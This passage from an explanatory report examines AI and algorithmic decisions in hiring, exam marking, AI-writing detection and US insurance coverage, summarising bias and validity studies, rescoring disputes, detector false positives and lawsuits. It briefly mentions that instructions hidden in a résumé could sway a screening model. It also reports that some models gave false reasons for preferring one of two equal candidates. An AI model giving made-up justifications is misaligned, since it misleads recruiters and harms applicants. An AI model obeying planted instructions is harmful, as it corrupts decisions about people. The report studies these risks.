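Here v·u measures how far the activation lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit moves every candidate to the midpoint, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart. It cut the gaps to below 2.5% in every test on four open models, and usually below 1%. It also reduced the bias linked to colleges, even though the researchers had derived the directions from unrelated examples, which suggests that the models had been inferring race.

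The edit reduced the models' general ability only slightly. Scores on a standard knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two versions of Gemma-3. But making the edit requires access to a model's internal numbers, so an employer that rents a closed model over the internet would need the developer to do it.

Tests that change only names can also miss bias against a way of speaking. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash score transcripts of practice interviews with 100 Indian and 100 British job seekers. The Indian transcripts received lower scores even after the researchers removed names and places. Changing the names in the Indian transcripts to signal another gender, caste or region had no significant effect.

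The scores varied with features such as vocabulary and sentence length, but British transcripts still scored higher after the researchers controlled for these. Bias may not explain the whole gap. The Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23, while half of the British participants were 30 or older, and some of the British participants probably had more work experience to talk about.

### Whether the model picks the better applicant

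A model's validity is whether it prefers better-qualified applicants, which is separate from whether it is biased. A tool that chose applicants at random would treat every group alike but be useless for finding the better-qualified ones. Validity is harder to test than bias because nobody knows for certain which of two real applicants would have done the job better.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built pairs of résumés in which one was known to be better qualified. They collected 186 job advertisements and separated each one's required qualifications from its preferred ones. For each advertisement, a language model wrote a résumé that met the requirements exactly. The researchers made weaker versions by removing one to three required qualifications and stronger versions by adding one to three preferred ones, so one résumé in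 each pair had all the relevant qualifications of the other and at least one more. Nine models compared the pairs and could decline to choose.

The figures below show how often five of the models chose the better-qualified applicant. Where there is a range, the result depended on whether Claude or Gemini had written the résumés.

| Model | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
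| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

Larger and newer models generally did better, so the best models of late 2026 would probably score higher. But employers may use smaller, cheaper models, and close comparisons are likely to be common when hundreds of people apply for a job.

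When the typical model erred, it refused to choose 93% of the time and picked the weaker applicant only 7% of the time. The small Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, picking the weaker applicant in 65% of its errors. A refusal does little harm if a person then compares the two applicants, but it can do as much harm as a rejection if the recruiter works down a ranking and never reaches the candidates the model couldn't choose between.

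Castleman and colleagues also gave the models pairs of résumés from equally qualified candidates that differed in signs of race or gender. The right response was to decline to choose, but most models did so less than 90% of the time. Some described the candidates as equal but then gave a false reason to prefer one, such as better formatting when the two résumés looked much the same. When the researchers required a choice, the models tended to pick White men least often, although GPT-5 showed negligible differences between groups.

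These results are probably optimistic. On anonymised real résumés from an online forum, the share of correct choices fell by 9 percentage points on average. For software engineering jobs, GPT-5 dropped from 94% to 87% and Llama 3.3 70B from 72% to 43%, mostly because both models more often declined to choose. The test also leaves out the decisions that recruiters find hardest, in which each applicant has something the other lacks.

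Roy and colleagues used a similar method on four newer open models, with jobs from the Indian labour market. Fifteen experts checked the invented résumés and agreed with the intended order 81% of the time. The researchers ran each test 20 times to allow for random variation. When an employer asks for a simple verdict, a model's answer can fail to reflect major gaps in a candidate's qualifications. For a backend software job, MiniMax-M3 lowered a candidate's average score from 72 to 59.5 after the researchers removed three required qualifications from the résumé. When asked only whether to shortlist or reject, it shortlisted both versions every time.

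Checking the criteria one by one helped some models much more than others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87% of the missing requirements, while MiniMax-M3 detected only 26%. This matters for products like Ashby's because a recruiter may reasonably assume the model has checked each criterion.

The order of the résumés could matter more than the candidates' qualifications. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the stronger of two résumés less than half the time when it came first, and far more often when it came second. In lists of four, the strongest candidate was most likely to be chosen when listed last. Employers can reduce this problem by running each comparison in both orders, which doubles the cost.

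The same audit found no significant differences linked to the caste associations of Indian surnames, but individual scores could still differ sharply. GPT-OSS-120B scored one version of a résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers searched for such cases after the main analysis, and in others the difference ran the opposite way, so these cases suggest unstable scoring more than caste bias. Instructions hidden in a résumé could also change the model's assessment if the system didn't mark the applicant's text as untrusted.

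Another way to measure validity is to compare a model's scores with what happened to real applicants. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues did this for about 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025). They counted a candidate as successful if the employer had, for example, invited them to an on-site interview or made an offer. The best general language models had an AUC of 0.77, meaning that a randomly chosen successful candidate had a 77% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5. Match Score, a model trained specifically on hiring data, reached 0.85.

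Racial gaps were also wider with the general models. For GPT-4o, the lowest-scoring racial group passed the cut-off at 77% of the rate of the highest-scoring group, compared with 96% for Match Score. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 80% as a sign of possible discrimination. The résumés contained no names, and the prompt included an instruction in capital letters not to judge people on protected characteristics. Unlike a paired test, this comparison doesn't hold qualifications constant, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the applicants.

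The researchers work for Eightfold, which makes Match Score and is the defendant in the California lawsuit over hidden applicant reports. Their measure of success may also favour the company's product, because it is based on employers' choices rather than job performance, and recruiters may have seen Eightfold's score before choosing.

### How closely reviewers follow biased recommendations

A biased model would do less harm if the person checking its recommendations corrected them. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested whether people do this. They recruited 528 people in the United States online, without selecting for hiring experience, and had them screen applicants for 16 occupations, half high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half low-status, such as housekeeper.

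In each round, a participant saw five résumés and had four minutes to choose three people for interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. All four were men, and a separate panel had rated their work histories as about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him, so the remaining choices came from people who had paid at least some attention.

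Participants did the first round without AI. In the next three rounds, in random order, they saw recommendations that the researchers had written to look like an AI system's. One set was neutral, one moderately biased and one severely biased. The moderately biased set copied the rates at which three real text-matching models had favoured White candidates, or reversed those rates. The severely biased set recommended both candidates from one racial group and neither from the other. Since participants had to choose three people, they nearly always chose a majority from one group. The table, based on Wilson and colleagues, compares how often the recommendations favoured White candidates with how often the participants did.

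| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderately favour other candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Only other candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

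People showed no significant racial preference when they worked without AI or received neutral advice from it. When the advice was moderately biased, their choices did not differ significantly from the recommendations. When the bias was severe, their choices did differ significantly, but they still followed the advice most of the time.

A low opinion of the AI gave participants only limited protection from its bias. When the recommendations excluded White candidates from high-status jobs, participants who rated the advice as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates than they had been without AI. Among participants who said the advice hadn't mattered to them, severe bias shifted choices by about 4% when it matched common stereotypes and by 49% when it ran against them, perhaps because they recognised only the familiar kind of bias. Previous hiring experience made no detectable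 difference, though this part of the analysis was exploratory.

The researchers also tested a possible remedy by having some participants take an implicit association test before screening the résumés and others take it afterwards. The test measures how quickly a person links racial groups with high or low status, and employers often use similar tests in bias training. Taking the test first made participants about 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job.

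This is limited evidence for the remedy. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The effect was also in which races people chose for which jobs across all the rounds combined, so it doesn't show that the test made people less inclined to follow the AI.

The design may also overstate how far people would defer to bad advice. The four main candidates were about equally qualified, so participants lost nothing by letting the recommendation break the tie. Those who saw only a few rounds were also unlikely to notice that the advice favoured one race. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often people would reject the advice when the model prefers a clearly weaker applicant. It does show that a reviewer who judges each case reasonably can pass on a bias that is visible only across many cases. In an essay for Brookings, the researchers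 argue that rules requiring a human in the loop don't adequately address this influence.

### Professionals overseeing a discriminatory system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The applicants were real people from an earlier stage, in which 528 members of the public did a timed addition task, as a stand-in for work, and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay.

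The researchers used these results to train predictive models called random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. No language model was involved. The "generic" version could use an applicant's gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" version could use neither. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with advice from the generic version, the fair version or neither. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

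The professionals who received advice also saw how much weight the system gave to each characteristic. The researchers told users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but the professionals were as likely to follow it as the fair system, and their oversight did not prevent its discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. The German and Italian professionals tended to prefer people of their own nationality, and they overrode the fair system's advice in line with that preference.

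The Commission has described the result in two ways. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they were just as likely to follow a system whether or not its designers had made it fair. Both can be true if the overseers did not follow either kind of system very often. If so, these professionals were less deferential than the participants in the American experiment. They had visible differences between applicants to judge by, and money at stake.

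The payment may also explain why the warning had so little effect. The generic hiring model was right in 91% of cases during training and the fair one in 85%, so a professional who wanted to earn more had some reason to accept discriminatory advice. In interviews and workshops afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. An employer that rewards recruiters only for speed or successful hires could create the same conflict.

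### Evidence from working recruiters

Records from a Danish recruitment agency give a more favourable picture of people working with AI. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 searches for candidates at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, software suggested candidates by comparing the text of the advertisement with CVs. The recruiter could examine the suggestions or skip them, and then searched a database of more than 180,000 CVs by hand.

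The recruiters' own lists were fairer to men and women than the software's. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the software's suggestions first and then searched for more candidates. Greater deliberation was also associated with fairer results. In this setting, human involvement reduced the software's gender bias, and the software seems to have helped the recruiters too.

Several features of the Jobindex recruiters' work may explain the contrast with the experiments. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs, ages and gender, so its recruiters had less opportunity to act on a prejudice. They viewed 106 CVs per vacancy on average and contacted 23 people, which is very different from how the British managers who only glanced at low-scoring applicants worked. The recruiters could also always look beyond the software's list, whereas participants who had four minutes to choose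 three people from five could not consider anyone else.

The Danish evidence has its own weaknesses. Recruiters chose when to use the suggestions, partly based on how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the vacancies in the two groups may have differed from the start. One of the two researchers works for Jobindex. The agency also doesn't know whom the employers hired, so the results concern the fairness of the candidate lists, not the quality of the hires.

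Experience doesn't guarantee good oversight either. Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better. Dell'Acqua attributes this to people making less effort when they expect the system to be right, which he calls "falling asleep at the wheel." Recruiters may therefore become less watchful as models improve and the remaining errors become harder to find.

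Reviewers can overrule the software often and still oversee it badly. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied companies that used job tests to recommend applicants, and found that managers who made more exceptions to the recommendations hired people who left sooner. The tests were not language models, and length of service is only one measure of a good hire. But the finding suggests that managers who overruled the test were often replacing a better prediction with a worse one. To find out whether its reviewers help, an employer would have to track how applicants turn out, and compare the cases where reviewers overruled the system with those where they followed it.

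## Machine-marked exams and AI-writing detectors in education

An exam board can find marking mistakes by giving the same essay to a human marker and comparing the marks, whereas an employer seldom learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. Some universities also run students' work through AI-writing detectors, which estimate how much of a text a language model wrote. Accusations of cheating are harder to check than marks, because rereading an essay doesn't establish who wrote it.

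### How software marks an essay

*Principles of AI use in marking*, Williamson's working paper for England's exam regulator, Ofqual, describes several ways for software to mark answers. The simplest is a fixed rule, such as one that gives a single mark to anyone who writes "oxygen". Examiners decide in advance which misspellings to accept and whether the chemical symbol counts.

A scoring engine learns from answers that people have already marked. Its developers turn each answer into measurements, such as length or vocabulary complexity, and train a model to predict the human mark from them. In the simplest engines, an expert can see how much each measurement contributed, and the same answer always gets the same mark. But the engine may rely on things the mark scheme doesn't reward, such as length, which can make the predictions more accurate because long essays tend to get higher marks.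 The engine can also learn any bias in the human marks.

An LLM can instead apply a written mark scheme to an essay, perhaps with a few marked examples, without training on past answers. This suits English exam boards, which rarely reuse questions and so rarely have marked answers to train on. The model can't pick up bias from a board's own examiners, but it may have learned bias from its general training data, which the board can't inspect. It may also give the same essay different marks on different occasions. Williamson cites research from 2024 and 2025 in which models trained for a particular essay question still tended to do better than general-purpose ones.

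Most English exam scripts are handwritten, so software must transcribe them before marking, which adds another source of error. During transcription, a language model may replace an unusual word with a common one or silently correct a mistake, so the mark would partly reflect words the student never wrote.

Many systems refer difficult answers to human markers. In Texas, according to the San Antonio Report, an answer can go to a human if it has fewer words than expected, is in another language or repeats too much of the question. A system can also refer answers that it marks with low confidence, but Williamson warns that the confidence measures of current models don't necessarily match their accuracy. Referral therefore helps with unusual answers, but not with an ordinary-looking essay that the software marks wrongly with high confidence.

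### The Massachusetts essays

Software marks many of the essays in Massachusetts's annual school tests. *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*, a page from the state's education department (DESE), explains the checks. In grades 3 to 8, the software gives the first score and trained people rescore 10% of responses. In grade 10, the software and a person each score every essay. People score any essays the software can't. The department calls the system "automated computer scoring" and does not specify whether it uses a language model.

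*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* reports that a temporary technical fault in 2025 produced wrong scores for about 1,400 of 750,000 essays. A teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, found the problem in mid-July, during the weeks when districts can query results, by comparing students' essays with their preliminary scores. One essay's score was off by one point and another's by two. A third essay had received 0 out of 7, and a district official who reread it gave it 6. The testing contractor, Cognia, rescored the affected essays and re-examined random batches. The state said the problem was resolved in early August.

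The number of affected students is less clear than the number of essays. According to the same account, one or two students were affected in each of 145 districts, or fewer than 300 in total, but 1,400 essays would average nearly ten per district. A few large districts with many affected essays could explain the difference.

The 10% check had little chance of correcting these scores individually. If the faulty scores were spread evenly over essays checked at that rate, people would have rescored about 140 of them and left 1,260 unchecked. Those 140 would have been scattered among about 75,000 rescored essays, where markers often disagree by a point or two. A six-point gap is much easier to notice, but only if someone looks for large gaps. Under the grade 10 procedure, a person would also have scored every essay that received a faulty score.

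### Paid rescoring in Texas

The State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) affect schools as well as students, because the state uses the results to grade schools and districts from A to F. State officials first mentioned automated scoring to legislators in August 2022 and announced the change in the fall of 2023, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). Kevin Brown, who led the state's association of school administrators, objected that there should have been some consensus beforehand on whether automated scoring was fair.

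Under the Texas Education Agency's hybrid model, an automated engine scores every written response first, and at least 25% then go to human scorers. A human score overrides the engine's. Parents and districts can also ask for a person to rescore a test for a $50 fee, which the state waives if the score changes because of an error. An official told the San Antonio Report that the fee is meant to stop districts from sending every test back. The agency pointed out that it had charged the fee for years before introducing automated scoring.

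The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that the Dallas school district submitted 5,420 tests for rescoring and that 35% of them, about 1,900, received higher scores. If the district paid $50 for each of the others, rescoring cost it about $176,000. The new scores arrived weeks after the school year ended, and in the meantime some students believed they had failed and might have to take a remedial class.

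The overturn rate, the share of appeals that succeed, does not measure the engine's error rate, because Dallas chose which tests to send and presumably picked those most likely to gain. Two human scorers would also disagree on some essays, so a changed score does not always mean the software was wrong. To separate engine errors from ordinary disagreement, the state could have two people independently score a random sample of essays, then compare how often they disagree with each other and with the engine. Some complaints about the engine have also had explanations other than scoring errors. When schools asked why so many answers had scored zero, the state let educators read them. *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, from ESC Region 13, one of the state's regional service centres for schools, reports that those students had strayed off topic or not answered the question.

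In December 2025, the Texas Education Agency began automatically rescoring the essay in a reading and language arts test whenever the student's total is within one point of the next performance level. These students have the most to gain from a single extra point. Students further from a boundary still depend on a parent or district willing to risk $50 for a rescore.

The Texas Tribune reports a larger correction in September 2026, when a manual rescoring gave about 27,200 students extra credit for text responses on the reading tests and improved the ratings of about a dozen districts. The essay engine may not have been at fault. An official's example, reported by Texas Public Radio (2026), was a student who typed "ferst" instead of "first", which suggests a fixed rule that was too strict about spelling. To find such cases, the state has subject experts read answers that don't fit the original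 rules. It doesn't lower anyone's score as a result, and students didn't have to appeal or pay.

### Agreement with examiners and the case for automation

Supporters of automated marking often cite its close agreement with human marks. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, from the e-Assessment Association, a trade body for digital assessment, describes a project in which AI marks agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time, over tens of thousands of responses. The system recorded every decision and referred answers to people when its confidence was low. The association doesn't name the project or specify the type of question.

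The significance of an agreement rate depends heavily on the type of question. If 85% of students get a one-mark question right, software that gives everyone the mark without reading the answers will agree with examiners 85% of the time. Agreement of 91% would be only slightly better than that, but it would be remarkable for essays marked out of 30. An average can also hide a group of students for whom the software works badly. If agreement is 70% for a tenth of the students and just over 93% for the rest, the overall figure is still 91%.

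Williamson notes that studies have found that the performance of AI marking varies between demographic groups, and argues that agreement with human marks is not enough to show that a system is valid. An exam board also needs evidence that the marks reflect what the exam is supposed to test, and evidence from one subject or group of students may not apply to another. On current evidence, Williamson finds no general case for AI marking in high-stakes qualifications.

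Human marking is also imperfect. Examiners get tired, and their standards drift over a long marking season. An essay may have several defensible marks, and English exam boards lack the time and money to have two people mark every script. Most students' marks therefore depend on one examiner, whose work nobody rechecks unless it falls into a quality sample or the student queries the result. A scoring engine that gives identical answers identical marks would make results depend less on luck.

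Automated marking can also be much faster. An approximate mark on a practice essay within a minute may help a student more than a careful one three weeks later, because the student can still revise the essay and a wrong mark does little harm. Some high-stakes tests have also long used automated scoring, including the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants, and TOEFL, a test of English.

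When software is the only marker, one fault can lower the marks of every student who writes in a certain way. A hiring model shared by many employers has the same drawback. Williamson cites the assessment researcher Newton, who argues that the public tolerates random error in exams better than bias because exams exist to replace favouritism in distributing opportunities.

### England's ban on AI as sole marker

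European Union law lists education among its high-risk uses of AI. England relies on its exam regulator, Ofqual, which forbids exam boards to use AI as the only marker. Ofqual (2024) dates the ban to a letter it sent them in September 2023. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains that the ban follows partly from Ofqual's rules, which define an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking".

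Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) says that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make AI-marked results unfair. Students in England can challenge a mark and get a review, but if the software's explanation of the mark is unreliable, neither the student nor the reviewer knows what to challenge. Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports that Ofqual's head, Ian Bauckham, told MPs in January 2026 that appeals would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker.

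Ofqual supports using AI to train new examiners and to check human marking. Bauckham gave MPs the example of detecting unexpected patterns in an examiner's marks, according to Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*. Software could in principle mark every script, compare its mark with the examiner's, and send the scripts with the largest differences to a senior examiner. This would extend second marking to students who currently get none.

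In July 2026 Ofqual replaced its AI policy with one that puts more emphasis on innovation but keeps the ban. That month Bauckham said that AI was already cutting costs and improving accuracy elsewhere in the qualifications system. *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (Dyson, 2026) quotes him as adding that AI is "not actually as good as you might think" at marking.

A teacher could technically comply with the ban on AI as sole marker by approving a chatbot's mark without checking the work. JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2025), the coursework rules of the exam boards' joint council, largely prevents this. Schools may let teachers use AI tools to help mark coursework, but a human assessor must review all of the work in full and decide the mark, whatever the tool's result. As written, this rule meets the standard of meaningful human oversight.

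The rule is hard to enforce, because a final mark looks the same whether or not the teacher read the work. A teacher who sees the AI's mark first may also be swayed by it, as people in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment were by biased recommendations. In November 2026 Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at St Paul's School in London, called the policy preposterous. He argued that there was no evidence that general chatbots can mark fairly and that teachers had not been trained to use them. HeadTopics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots* reports that the council replied that AI must never be the sole or primary means of marking.

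### What a detector's flag is worth

Turnitin, best known for its plagiarism-checking software, also sells a widely used AI-writing detector. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*, a page for staff, reports a test on 800,000 papers from before 2019, when students could hardly have used a chatbot. The detector wrongly identified 0.7% of them as AI-written.

A low false-positive rate does not mean that few accusations are wrong. The share of wrong accusations also depends on how many students cheat. Let p be the share of essays that are AI-written, s the share of those that the detector flags, and w the share of human-written essays that it flags by mistake. Then:

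share of flags that are wrong = (1 − p)w / [ps + (1 − p)w]

Take 1,000 essays and a detector that finds 90% of AI-written work and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| AI-written essays | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 9 | 9% |
| 10 | 9 | about 10 | 52% |

With 10 AI-written essays, a flagged student is slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty, even though the detector's accuracy hasn't changed. A university that doesn't know how many of its students cheat can't tell what share of its flags are wrong. That share also rises if AI-written text becomes harder to detect. If the detector found only half of the 100 AI-written essays, it would make 50 correct flags and still make 9 wrong ones, so 15% of its flags would be wrong.

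Honest students risk a false flag with every essay they submit. At Turnitin's 0.7% false-positive rate, a student who submits 24 essays over a degree has about a 16% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. They may not be, since a student whose natural style resembles a chatbot's could be flagged repeatedly while most others never are.

The best argument for detectors uses the same arithmetic. If a teacher submits only essays that already look suspicious for other reasons, and half of these are AI-written, only about 1% of the flags will be wrong, provided the teacher's reasons are independent of what the detector measures. A teacher who is suspicious because the prose is smooth and generic may be responding to the same features as the software, in which case the flag adds much less evidence.

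### Australian Catholic University

Australian Catholic University (ACU) recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged academic misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, according to internal documents described by Y94 (2025). The university used Turnitin's detector, even though Turnitin warned that the tool might be inaccurate and shouldn't be the sole basis for action against a student. Bergin (2025) investigated for Australia's ABC News and found that many of the accused had done nothing wrong.

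A final-year nursing student named Madeleine received an email headed "Academic Integrity Concern" while she was on a hospital placement and applying for graduate jobs. The investigation took six months. During that time her transcript read "results withheld", which could have put off employers.

NDTV reports that the university's case could rest on a single AI-generated report highlighting the suspect passages. Students learned of the accusation at the end of the semester, with little time to respond, and had to prove their innocence. Dataconomy describes emails in which staff told students to hand over extensive documentation, including handwritten material. Such evidence can help an honest student who kept notes, but a student who wrote straight onto a laptop may have none. Staff also had little to examine, because highlighting shows which passages the software flagged but is not evidence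 of who wrote them.

ACU's deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, said the figures were substantially overstated and that the university had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigation. That would be about 1,500 students if the total of 6,000 were right. The dismissals don't measure the detector's accuracy, because some guilty students may have been cleared and some innocent ones may have failed to prove their case. ACU stopped using the detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective.

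### Newby v. Adelphi University

Turnitin gave an AI score of 100% to a history essay by Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State. The violation report didn't explain how the software had reached that score, according to *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat*. Newby denied using AI and said his only help had come from a tutor in the university's programme for autistic students. After a hearing, Adelphi recorded a violation of its integrity code. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that a second offence could have led to expulsion.

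Newby appealed within the university, complaining that it had denied him the fair hearing and choice of adviser promised in its student bill of rights. Newsday reports that an official rejected the appeal and wrote that other faculty members had also reviewed the matter. In court, Adelphi argued that Turnitin was reliable and that the professor had also relied on the essay's content and on experience grading thousands of papers. By that account, a person did exercise judgment and several colleagues agreed, but their agreement added little independent evidence if they all knew about the 100% score before they read the essay.

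Newby sued in July 2025 under Article 78, a New York procedure for challenging decisions as arbitrary and capricious, as the law firm Steptoe explains. On 28 January 2026 Judge Randy Sue Marber held that the finding and the rejection of the appeal were "without valid basis and devoid of reason", and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record, according to Rutgers Bloustein School's *Samuel Quoted in AI Lawsuit Against Student* (2026). Marber sits on the New York State Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name, so the decision doesn't bind other courts. A student can also win an Article 78 case without a general ruling on whether AI detectors work, because the case concerns whether the university had a rational basis for its decision. Few students can hire a lawyer, as Newby's family did.

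### Evidence beyond the detector

Many institutions now tell staff not to rely on a flag alone. The University of Melbourne requires additional evidence before anyone reports misconduct, but interviews by its student magazine, Farrago, suggest that staff often fail to distinguish clearly between a flag and evidence. Ofqual's April 2026 guidance treats detection tools as one source of evidence, not the sole determinant, according to Digital Watch's *England’s Ofqual advises awarding bodies on AI risks in qualifications*. Such rules help only if the other evidence could clear the student. A search for further signs of guilt will usually find something, such as an unusual phrase or a better essay than last time.

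A false accusation does harm even if the university later withdraws it. The University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* reports that researchers surveyed 22 students who had been through misconduct investigations and found high levels of distress. The sample is small and doesn't separate students whom a detector had flagged from the others.

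Bauckham considers teachers' knowledge of their pupils the best defence against AI cheating, because teachers can notice when coursework doesn't match a pupil's earlier work. A university lecturer with 300 students can't know each one's writing as a schoolteacher might. LBC's *Pupils who use AI to complete coursework face ‘life-altering’ penalties, Ofqual says* reports 100 proven cases of AI plagiarism in England's main school qualifications in summer 2025, up from 85 a year earlier. The figure covers only cases that schools and exam boards could prove, so it is weak evidence of how many pupils cheated.

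Changing the assessment avoids having to guess who wrote an essay. In Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026), Bauckham announced forthcoming proposals to change coursework in A-level history and English, because it is increasingly hard to tell whether unsupervised writing is a student's own. The options he has mentioned include closer supervision and a written or spoken exam linked to the coursework. A student who can explain an essay's argument and sources in conversation gives an examiner direct evidence of understanding, which a detector score does not provide.

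## Health insurers' denials of care in the United States

American health insurers can refuse to pay for care before, during or after treatment. Under prior authorization, an insurer pays for a treatment only if it has approved it in advance. Insurers also review care while a patient is receiving it, and claims for payment afterwards. A patient whose insurer stops paying for a nursing facility must either leave or run up a bill that the insurer may never cover, and may be too ill to dispute the decision.

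Patients have sued UnitedHealth and Cigna, two of the largest insurers, for allegedly leaving medical decisions to software after promising that clinicians would make them. Neither disputed system is a language model, but the cases have produced a detailed record of what can happen when a clinician is only nominally in charge.

### How nH Predict forecasts a stay

nH Predict is a predictive model that forecasts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Much of this care takes place in skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy to people recovering from an illness, injury or operation. A company called naviHealth created the tool, and UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020, having used nH Predict since July 2019.

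Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* summarizes the description of the tool in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth. The tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age and living situation with those of 6 million other patients in a database, then estimates a length of stay and a discharge date.

A forecast of how long a patient will need care can be accurate on average and still be wrong for many individuals. If similar patients needed 17 days on average, some may have needed 10 and others 30, and a few facts about a new patient won't show how many days that patient will need. The length of past stays may also reflect when insurers stopped paying, not just when patients had recovered. A forecast can still help a family plan for a discharge, provided a clinician examines the patient's progress before the insurer ends coverage.

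### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who had a Medicare Advantage plan. Private insurers run these plans for people covered by Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for those aged 65 and over. According to the complaint, Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. After he spent a month in a nursing facility, his doctor ordered physical therapy. Two and a half weeks later, UnitedHealth decided he could safely go home, although a therapist's notes described his muscles as paralysed and weak. The insurer rejected his appeal. He stayed in the facility for another year, until his death, and paid about $150,000.

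Another patient, Dale Tetzloff, went to a nursing facility after a stroke, and UnitedHealth stopped paying after 20 days. He got 20 more days on appeal, but his doctor had recommended 100 in total. He paid about $70,000 over the next ten months.

The two families sued in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them, but he allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents had described "clinical services staff" and "physicians" as making claim decisions. The plaintiffs say the documents did not mention AI, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. The judge later limited the contract claims to breaches of those documents.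 The main question is therefore whether clinicians made the decisions, and UnitedHealth could lose even if nH Predict's forecasts were good.

In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs also argue that members overpaid for their insurance because their premiums were meant to pay for a human review process that UnitedHealth replaced with nH Predict. In September 2026, the court allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence to this claim based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator.

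The complaint's most serious allegation, which cites an investigation by the news site STAT, is that employees who departed from the forecasts were disciplined and fired, even when patients needed more care. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* reports that internal naviHealth documents set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days. If the target applied to each stay, a 20-day forecast left less than five hours of leeway. If it applied to the average over many patients, an employee could extend one person's stay but would have to shorten others to compensate. Either way, clinicians would have had a strong reason not to use their authority to disagree with the forecast.

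UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. In a 2023 statement quoted by the Wisconsin Law Journal, it described the tool as a guide that helps it tell providers and families what care a patient may need. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies every allegation it doesn't expressly admit. No court has yet decided who is right. Even if the software never issued a denial, staff may still have followed the dates it forecast almost without exception. Records of how often coverage ended on the forecast date, and of what happened to employees who chose another date, would help settle the question.

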